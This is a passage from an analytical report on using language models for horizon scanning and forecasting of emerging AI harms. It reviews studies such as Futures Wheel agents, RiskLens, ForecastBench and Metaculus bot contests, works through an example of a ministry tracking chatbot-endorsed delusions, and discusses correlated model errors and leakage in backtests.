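Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot what kinds of weak signal might give early warning of an outbreak. It listed eight, including school absences, sales of antiviral drugs and dead birds. These suggestions are sensible but familiar. When they asked a different question, about which signals might show a disease spreading beyond the first outbreak, Copilot gave practically the same answer.

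The team also asked Copilot to guess how a panel of experts would vote on the likely cause of future pandemics. Copilot gave a substantial minority of the votes to bacteria, while the Brazilian experts the team had surveyed overwhelmingly chose viruses. Miles and colleagues suggest using such differences to challenge experts who all think alike, but they warn against taking the invented votes at face value. Their suggestion seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the votes as a Delphi study.

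*BackTrend* (2026) sets models a harder task. Each model must name at least ten scientific problems that were weak signals in a given period and rank them from most to least confident. Some systems also receive documents as evidence. Dated, ranked answers are much easier to check than a general list of ideas. But the task covers research problems, so a model that does well on it might still be poor at anticipating harm.

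### Simulated agents on a Futures Wheel

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments on AI risks, described in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They automated the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. In the original method, participants write a development in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. The resulting chart leads from first-order to second-order consequences and finally to systemic ones, which affect society as a whole.

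Fröhling and colleagues chose four products at different stages of development:

- a chatbot companion, already in wide use
- a soft toy that uses AI to answer children's science questions, which companies were testing in homes
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, then in small trials
- an app that would match people seeking to end their lives with service providers, which existed only as an idea

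Six simulated agents worked through the wheel separately for each product. All six used GPT-4.1 mini, but each had instructions to adopt a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The agents classified their own third-round consequences as risks, benefits or unclear, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers repeated the process 30 times per product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot, which the models condensed into 27 and 47 risks respectively.

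These totals depend heavily on the set-up. In a pilot without the different attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. In another pilot, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 from GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers used the smaller model because it was faster and cost about 75 times less, and much stronger models have come out since. However, a longer list is not necessarily better, and the experts rated only the smaller model's risks.

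The totals also overstate the variety of risks. Seven of the 31 representative risks published for the griefbot concern strain on mental health services, disruption to them or spending on them. Across all four products, the agents produced few technical risks and none about the environment.

### How people's lists compared

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in Futures Wheels on a website. In each group, 24 people worked unaided and the other 18 could ask an AI for suggestions. The researchers then classified the consequences and removed duplicates in the same way as for the agents.

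| Source of the list | Risks per product | Share that raters judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 27–47 | 93% (experts), about 75% (domain leaders) |
| People working unaided | 7–17 (experts), 14–20 (laypeople) | 12–43%, except for 100% in one case |
| People with optional AI help | 23–32 (experts), 13–23 (laypeople) | 43–63% |

Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing whether an agent or a person had suggested them. They considered the risks suggested by people less systemic and less novel than the agents' risks, but more likely and more severe. Laypeople's lists were more emotional and personal, with items like "People could lose their jobs", while the agents wrote about market volatility and regulatory fragmentation.

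Some of the gap may come from how Fröhling and colleagues ran the comparison. 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different 120 rated the human ones, so one group may have been more generous. The researchers had also told the agents to produce systemic consequences, using a definition adapted from guidance on the EU's AI Act. Raters saw a definition of systemic risk beside each item, so the 93% partly shows that the agents followed their instructions.

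Novelty scores were low for both the agents and the humans. The agents' risks averaged between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5, depending on the product, and most of the human averages were between 1 and 2.3. Fröhling and colleagues accept that language models tend to rework what people have already anticipated, and that the risks in their study are not true "unknown unknowns".

Seven domain leaders with backgrounds matching the three less mature products also reviewed the risks in interviews. They found the agents' lists broad, and some said it was easier to start from a list than from a blank page. But they rejected some items as too vague or as true of any AI product, and they added 19 risks of their own. One leader asked what would happen if a child told only the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. Another worried that the app for assisted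 dying could open a grey market in drugs.

The question about the toy would be more useful to a regulator than the agents' warning that "developmental delays and emotional difficulties are prevalent", because it describes a specific failure that a manufacturer could prevent. But the leaders may have thought of the question because they had just read the agents' list. The study had no comparison group of similar leaders working without a list, so it can't show how much the agents helped.

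### Plausible risks without outcomes

The raters judged how likely each risk seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, but nobody checked the risks against actual events. The study therefore doesn't show how often the agents or the people were right, or whether either would have warned anyone in time.

The raters may also have been too easily convinced. For every product, they gave the agents' risks an average likelihood of at least 3.57 out of 5, closer to "likely" than to the middle of the scale. Yet the griefbot list includes the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity. Most of the agents' risks are also chains in which one development leads to another. Each added step makes a chain less likely, but the extra detail may make it sound more convincing.

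Companion chatbots are a limited test of the model's predictions, because people had already documented harm from them before the study. The published list of 21 risks includes dependence on AI for emotional support, but not a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. The model could have learned about dependence from earlier research, so including it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

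A scan for systemic risks may also miss harms that affect one person at a time. One leader set aside a decline in children's social skills because it was not systemic, and another said the same of family conflicts over assisted dying. The 2018 and 2020 lists of AI threats left out or gave little weight to sexual deepfakes and AI-assisted stalking for similar reasons. A government that used the agents' method would need to search separately for serious harm to individuals.

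Fröhling and colleagues have published the risks that the agents and the people each listed, so outsiders could eventually turn them into scorable questions and compare the two groups' hit rates. That comparison would be far more informative than another round of ratings.

### Matching new products with old incidents

Another approach is to look for past harms involving similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) does this with 2,034 incidents from AIAAC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch new software. A user describes a product, and RiskLens lists the five past incidents it ranks as most relevant. A language model then explains how the product might go wrong in similar ways and suggests precautions.

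The ranking uses eight features, such as the type of technology, the field in which people use it and the scale of its operation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigns these features to every product and incident. RiskLens then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and incident share that feature and 0 otherwise, and s measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.178. An incident that scores 0.30 without a technology match would score 0.58 with one.

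For the email marketing tool Selzy, RiskLens picked a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system that compared only the wording of the descriptions picked an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. The phishing case is more useful to Selzy's developers.

GPT-4o picked the incident RiskLens had selected in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2%). For products collected later, between November 2024 and June 2026, it did so in 128 of 150 (85.3%). But Tang and colleagues had also trained the ranking on GPT-4o's relevance scores, so these results partly show that RiskLens learned GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. That agreement is reassuring, although independent specialists would have been better judges.

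Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. They rated their second plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. The study had no control group, and people might prefer their second plan after thinking about a product for an hour or more, even without RiskLens.

The participants also suggested new considerations, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. After the researchers added 13 features based on these suggestions, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 91.4% of comparisons. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to give weight to similar considerations, so it is hard to say how much the system had improved.

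None of the tests checked whether the listed incidents predicted what went wrong later. The dataset could support such a test, since it contains 9,688 products collected up to October 2024 and 1,688 incidents from the following 20 months. Researchers could find products that later appeared in an incident and check whether the harm resembled one of the five that RiskLens had listed using only earlier incidents. The sample might be tiny because many small products never make the news, but even 30 cases would be more informative than hundreds of judgements by GPT-4o.

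RiskLens can't detect a harm that resembles nothing in its records. It is better suited to warning one company about what has already gone wrong at another, which could still prevent a great deal of damage because companies often repeat one another's mistakes.

### Systems already in use

Some automated scanning systems are in regular use. The NIHR Innovation Observatory has used SCANAR for scans on topics including Alzheimer's disease and AI in health care, and a weekly scan of health screening news entered its second year in 2026. Practitioners in the OECD and World Economic Forum survey described systems that monitor supply chains and collect news from many sources. None of these examples includes a documented case of a system flagging an AI harm before people did.

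Such a case may exist without having been published, since companies and security agencies have reasons to keep their systems private. But a scanner that reads the news would rarely be the first to notice a harm, because a journalist has to write about it first. It could still alert officials sooner. For example, a system that monitored Reddit might have found the first deepfake forum weeks before the first in-depth article about it. The alert would have come too late for the first victims, but websites and lawmakers could have started responding earlier.

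To show that a system had done this, its operators would need to record the date and wording of every alert, including false alarms. Outsiders could then compare the alerts with the earliest public reports of each harm. They would also need to know how many alerts staff received and which they acted on, because a correct alert among 5,000 others may be useless. SCANAR already records its searches and every article it retrieves, so the NIHR Innovation Observatory could begin such a trial with its weekly scan by adding its analysts' decisions to those records.

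## Language models as forecasters of the risks a scan turns up

A scan usually gives officials a list of risks without probabilities. Language models can now supply probabilities within minutes, and on questions about the next few months they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Emerging AI risks are harder to forecast because the events may be rare, years away and unlike anything in past data. Researchers have only begun to test AI forecasters on events like these.

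### From question to probability

An AI forecaster is a language model with search tools and instructions for making forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described trying one from the company FutureSearch. He asked it for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (helper programs that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave an answer of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that many people would not bother to use a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness.

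A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs simpler forecasters, which it calls bots, to compare language models with one another. They all work in much the same way:

1. A search service collects recent news about the question.
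2. The language model receives the question, its background and resolution criteria, a summary of the news, and the date.
3. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Its instructions tell it to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
4. The model gives a probability. The bot repeats the forecast until it has five, then submits one combined figure.

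More elaborate systems first split the question into parts. Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, then keeps only relevant and recent results. Several models make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Splitting a question into sub-questions seems to improve a model's forecasts a little. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a model forecast 500 questions with and without research on three to five sub-questions for each. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.132 with the extra research and 0.141 without it. But the researchers did the extra research two days later, so some of the improvement may have come from fresher news.

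The low price could change how governments use forecasts. At $8 each, monthly forecasts for all 72 issues in the higher education scan would cost about $6,900 a year, while a team of human superforecasters can charge thousands of dollars for a single question. Some researchers already publish AI forecasts alongside human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community.

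### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, had concluded that several AI systems had probably caught up. Cassi AI's system ranked highest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

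The test uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from templates, using regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. The institute considers the market questions a better test of judgement, because models are especially good at looking up past figures and calculating base rates. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions as well.

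The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

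Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market's current price. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the results of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August and found none that demonstrably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore have been very hard to beat, and good results on these questions are weak evidence of how a system would do without a price to start from. A newly noticed AI risk usually has no market price, and often lacks the series of past figures that a dataset question needs.

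### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus' contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 of them. The questions included whether OpenAI would apply to sell shares to the public before 15 March, what petrol would cost in the US in April, and where March would rank among the warmest on record.

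The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' work. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. If the answer was yes, the bot team's score was

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

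A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table gives each season's average in a more familiar form.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? | Bots' equivalent if professionals gave the actual outcome 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
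| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equal. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly six points either side of the gap, so the bots' equivalent in the last column could be from about 66% to 74%.

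Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.1 in the summer because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

The results have changed some forecasters' minds. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close. He works with Preseen, but he could cite a public contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, in which AI systems held five of the top ten places that August.

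### Ranking projects instead of giving probabilities

Horizon scanners often rank issues without estimating a probability for each, and language models may be good at ranking too. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise.

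Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. The researchers turned each model's 870 predictions into a ranking and compared it with rankings by 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs. The people's rankings correlated with the actual results at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best person.

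With only 30 projects, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.87 for that best correlation. Picking the best of several models also makes its result look somewhat better than it would on new projects. The managers were not proven forecasters, so the contest doesn't show that models beat the best human forecasters at this task.

A scanning team could use the same method on its own list. Ranking the 35 issues that reached the conservation panel's workshop would take 1,190 comparisons, which is impractical for a person but feasible for a model. Nobody has tested whether the ranking would be any good. A Kickstarter campaign is much easier to judge than a possible harm, because each project has a detailed page and a result within weeks.

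### Rare events and large outbreaks

About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus contest resolved as yes. A bot could do well on such questions and still be poor at distinguishing a 1% risk from a 10% risk. Testing this skill against real events is slow, because hundreds of rare-event questions may produce only a handful of yes answers.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by asking about simulated worlds. They ran a city-building game to a certain point, gave 24 models a written report on the city, and asked them about later events such as disasters. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. If a plane crashed in 15 of the replays, the true probability of a crash was about 1.5%.

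Every model overestimated the probability of the rare events. The true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Errors this large could lead people to take precautions that aren't worth the cost. If the cost-loss rule justifies a precaution only when the risk is above 2%, a 1.5% risk doesn't justify it, but even the lowest average forecast would have triggered it.

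The models ran at low reasoning settings and had only the written report, so a full forecasting system might do better. More capable models also overestimated less. But models may overestimate probabilities on real questions too. In the test by Bosse and colleagues, 29% of the questions resolved as yes, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%.

When Lee and colleagues asked about quantities, the models made the opposite mistake and set their upper estimates too low. The models named levels that the outcome should have exceeded only 25% of the time. In a strategy game, the outcome exceeded them 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and for real measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, it did so 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. If the pattern holds for AI harms, models may exaggerate the chance that a new harm will appear but underestimate how far it will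 spread.

These tests covered weeks of real time at most, and the Metaculus questions resolved within months. A scan that looks five or ten years ahead needs forecasts over periods for which current AI systems have no track record. Many AI risks also depend on how quickly AI improves, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 both groups gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

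Small differences between forecasts matter more when probabilities are low. When Alexander asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. An official whose threshold for acting is 2% would respond only to Preseen's forecast.

### What would happen if a government acted

Officials often need a conditional forecast, such as how many people a product will harm if a new rule takes effect. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026, who were working on a new test, expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

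Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about what happened later in the simulated strategy game, then asked them to revise a forecast. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often revised them by too much or too little, and overall the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the first ones.

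The models did better on a simulated epidemic in which some of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. But for the same epidemic without a vaccine, only seven of 24 beat standard epidemic equations. Those equations are a useful check on a model's forecast, but no comparable equations exist for most AI harms.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a government is more likely to regulate companion chatbots after a surge in reported harm, so a forecaster could correctly predict more harm in years with a rule than in years without one, even if the rule prevents some harm.

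One possible remedy is to include enough other conditions, such as the level of harm before the rule, to isolate the rule's effect. AI systems can work through far more combinations than people can, and at least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. Simulations can also help, because researchers can change one decision and replay everything else.

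### Writing the question

In all these tests, the forecaster received a question that someone else had chosen. A scan produces notes, which somebody has to turn into questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute did this by hand, interviewing 24 people, mostly specialists, to develop questions about risks from advanced AI. Language models can now do much of the question writing.

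Bosse and colleagues gave their system 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, as starting points. A model with web search suggested up to seven rough questions for each. Another model added dates and resolution criteria, and others checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. The system wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after running these checks and removing duplicates. Months later, AI agents looked up the answers.

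After a human forecaster checked 100 of the results, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the agents got about 5% of the answers wrong. Three questions in the sample needed cancelling, one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the data. Outside forecasters were stricter about quality, accepting about 75% of a separate sample, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and considering 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

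The agents had particular trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened. If Google finds no news of a US attack on Greenland, there almost certainly wasn't one, but a lack of news proves little about an entry in a sanctions database. Questions about new AI harms are often more like the sanctions example. A system that takes a lack of news to mean that nothing happened could score a correct warning as a false alarm.

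The text a model starts from also affects the questions it writes. Bosse and colleagues found that models asked to invent their own subjects tended to repeat themselves or propose topics that were too broad. Other systems also start from the news, such as the one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which writes questions with short answers instead of yes-or-no questions. The news mostly covers subjects that people have already noticed, and a horizon scan could give these systems less familiar ones.

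But the rules for a good test question may filter out the risks that a scan is looking for. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions that would resolve soon and whose answers were not almost certain in advance, which makes sense for comparing forecasters. A government would have to change these instructions. Otherwise, the system might discard a question about a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in 2032 and keep one about a committee meeting that has a 40% chance of happening this year.

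### One signal, from note to decision

Suppose a horizon scanner at a health ministry notes that long conversations with chatbots may deepen people's delusions. In a plain list of issues, this would get a paragraph and a recommendation that officials watch it. The ministry could go further, as the example below shows with illustrative numbers.

The ministry first needs something to count. It asks 20 hospitals to record, for each person admitted with a first episode of psychosis, whether a chatbot had repeatedly endorsed the person's delusion. Counting news stories would mostly measure journalists' interest. The ministry then writes a question: "Will at least 5% of people admitted with a first episode of psychosis to the 20 hospitals in 2028 have had a delusion that a chatbot endorsed, according to the ministry's report due by 31 March 2029?"

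Under the resolution criteria, a case counts if two psychiatrists separately read the patient's chat records and agree that a chatbot endorsed the delusion in at least three conversations of an hour or more during the month before admission. Patients who don't share their records stay in the total but don't count as cases. If fewer than 15 hospitals report, the ministry cancels the question.

In January 2028, an AI forecaster answers the question five times, with probabilities of 5%, 7%, 8%, 11% and 19%. The ministry uses the median, 8%. It asks for a new forecast every three months, and sooner if a major company changes how its chatbot handles long conversations.

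| Date | New evidence | How likely the evidence is if the answer will be yes, compared with no | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2028 | None | – | 8% |
| 15 April 2028 | 2% of admissions in the first quarter | Half as likely | 4% |
| 15 July 2028 | 6% of admissions in the second quarter | Eight times as likely | 26% |

Each update multiplies the odds by the figure in the third column. The odds at 8% are 8 to 92, or 0.087. Halving them gives 0.043, a probability of about 4%, and multiplying that by eight gives odds of 0.35, a probability of about 26%. Officials can use this calculation to check whether a change in the forecast is reasonable, even if the AI forecaster doesn't do it explicitly.

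The ministry also decides in advance what it will do at each forecast probability. A warning to psychiatrists would cost $400,000 and, if the answer turns out to be yes, prevent $20 million of harm, so it is worth sending when the forecast is above 2%. A rule requiring companies to interrupt long conversations with users who show signs of delusion would cost $6 million and prevent $30 million of harm in the same case, so its threshold is 20%. The ministry therefore sends the warning in January. When the forecast reaches 26% in July, a named official has 30 days to start work on the rule or publish reasons for not doing so.

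The July decision is the main advantage over a plain list. With only the list, officials would have no agreed way to tell that the problem had grown, and nobody would have to respond. The ministry can also score its forecasts in 2029 and compare the AI forecaster with its own experts. If the rule might take effect during 2028, the question should specify what happens in that case, because a successful rule could change the answer from yes to no.

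The ministry could still miss the risk, because many people with delusions never go to hospital and others delete their chats or refuse to share them. The 5% threshold is also arbitrary. If the hospitals admitted 10,000 such patients and 490 met the criteria, the answer would be no, even though the problem was serious.

The count could also overstate the risk. People who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots for longer because they are ill, and the number of cases could double because twice as many people use chatbots. A company could test whether long conversations make delusions worse by interrupting those conversations for a randomly chosen half of its consenting users and comparing the two groups. The ministry might want that study before passing an expensive rule, but the $400,000 warning would be easy to justify in the meantime.

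## How automated scanning for AI harms can fail

The health ministry in the last example started with one note about one risk, but an automated scanner could give it thousands, some with errors that are hard to spot. Human scans also produce false alarms, rely on late news and are ignored, and automation mostly makes these problems worse. It also adds new ones, such as tools having learned the answers to a test during training, and AI systems judging harm caused by other AI systems.

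### More alarms than anyone can read

A language model can keep listing risks for as long as it runs. In the Futures Wheel study, the simulated agents produced roughly 100 consequences each time they worked through a product. RiskLens lists five past incidents for each product, so running it on all 10,443 products in its dataset would produce 52,215 warnings. At two minutes per warning, one person would need about 1,740 hours to review them, roughly a working year. Because real harms are rare, most of the warnings would be false alarms even if the tool were quite accurate.

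Human panels also raise mostly false alarms, but writing up each issue takes work, which limits how many they raise. A language model removes almost all of that work, but checking each suggested risk takes as much work as before.

Staff can have another model rank the alerts and read only the top of the list, but somebody then has to check whether it ranks real alerts too low. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 alerts a month, ten of them real, and staff can read 150. They read the 100 that rank highest, which include six of the real ones, and 50 chosen at random from the other 900. In any one month, the random sample has about a 20% chance of containing at least one of the four real alerts that the ranking missed. Over a year the chance rises to 94%, so staff would probably learn that the ranking has a problem. By then the ranking would have missed 48 real alerts, and the sample would have recovered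 two or three of them.

Merging similar alerts saves time, but it can hide a new harm inside a familiar category. A tool that used MIT's list of AI risks, for example, would group sexual deepfakes with fraud and blackmail.

### Many models, one opinion

A government could also ask several models about each alert and keep only the alerts they agree on. This helps only if the models make different mistakes.

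*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports estimates from 241 models, built by 33 developers, of how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The question came from an earlier survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

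The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models agree, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 5.8 percentage points instead of 4.6. That is still far below the researchers' standard deviation of 23 points.

Kauk doesn't think these are 241 separate opinions, so their agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be. The models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts, and the choices developers made in training the models. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Models released since early March 2026 gave more similar answers than older ones did.

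Two results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer barely changed their best guess but raised the top of their range. Kauk thinks recent models may draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but the study doesn't show this, and newer models would also agree if they shared more training data.

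The 10% figure could still be right, but the models' agreement adds very little evidence for it, and an official who already knew the results of the expert surveys should hardly change their mind. The models also agreed about the cause, choosing loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers and malicious use in almost none. That question was about extinction, so the result doesn't mean that models would overlook fraud. But a scanning team that asked 241 models for the main danger would mostly get the same suggestion.

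### How much a second model adds

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of asking more forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions. At that level, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and 241 models would be equivalent to only 1.3. Spiro gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between people's errors. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, and 241 people are equivalent to 4.9.

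These were older models, from the time of GPT-4o. The correlation also doesn't prove that they shared mistaken beliefs, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people picked random numbers between 40% and 60%, on questions where half the answers were yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.99 without their sharing any beliefs. The figure for people comes from other research, so it may not be comparable.

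Multiple-choice tests give clearer evidence of shared errors because a model can be wrong in several ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, as did models from the same developer.

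For a horizon scan, it matters even more whether different models suggest the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own style and ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) strongly criticise that research in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They point out that any two answers to the same request will look alike because they share a subject and a format. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity, but that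 study collected no human answers for comparison. In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river, and the rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

Models do produce some unusual ideas, so a scanning team could ask for many answers, set aside the most common and read the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied, although a more varied list of risks may also contain more nonsense. Changing the language is less promising, because *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found a similar lack of variety across 23 models and 13 languages.

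Combining models can still make probability estimates more accurate if the models are weighted by their track records. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used 160 old prediction-market questions to train a formula that gives different weights to 15 models. On 94 newer questions, the formula was more accurate than any single model. Training it requires similar questions with known answers, which a ministry won't have for a new kind of harm.

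Human panels at different scanning agencies can overlook the same things if they read the same journals. With automated scanning, though, dozens of governments could end up using the same three or four models and treat their similar lists as confirmation of one another.

### Tests with the answers included

A backtest tests a method on past events as if nobody yet knew the outcomes. This lets researchers evaluate a scanner without waiting years, but a language model asked to look ahead from January 2018 may have been trained on text about what happened afterwards.

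Even a faint memory of the outcome greatly reduces a model's forecasting error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the effect as a pull towards the right answer. Suppose a model would forecast 20% without leaked knowledge, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.64. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.16.

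In this model, the distortion is largest for events that surprised people at the time and then received heavy coverage. These are the events someone would choose to test a horizon scanner. Sexual deepfakes surprised most specialists in 2017 and have been widely covered since, so if a model "predicts" them from 2016 documents, that is very little evidence that it can detect emerging risks.

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions whose outcomes came after the training data ended. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the older questions and would have failed the check, although none could have memorised the answers. Training data is legitimately more useful for predicting events soon after it ends than events months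 later, and scores alone can't distinguish that advantage from leakage.

Zhang and Stadie propose two better ways to detect leakage. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the date the training data ends, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop at once. This requires a known end date and many questions close to it. The second compares the model with an older one that can't have seen the outcomes, but it can mislead if the older model is too weak to show the normal advantage on recent events. When Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to leading models, they found one sign of leakage at the date the training data ended and no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious.

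A model with search tools can also find the answer during the test. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 old forecasting questions, using the search engines' own filters to exclude anything published after each question opened. The filters failed badly:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
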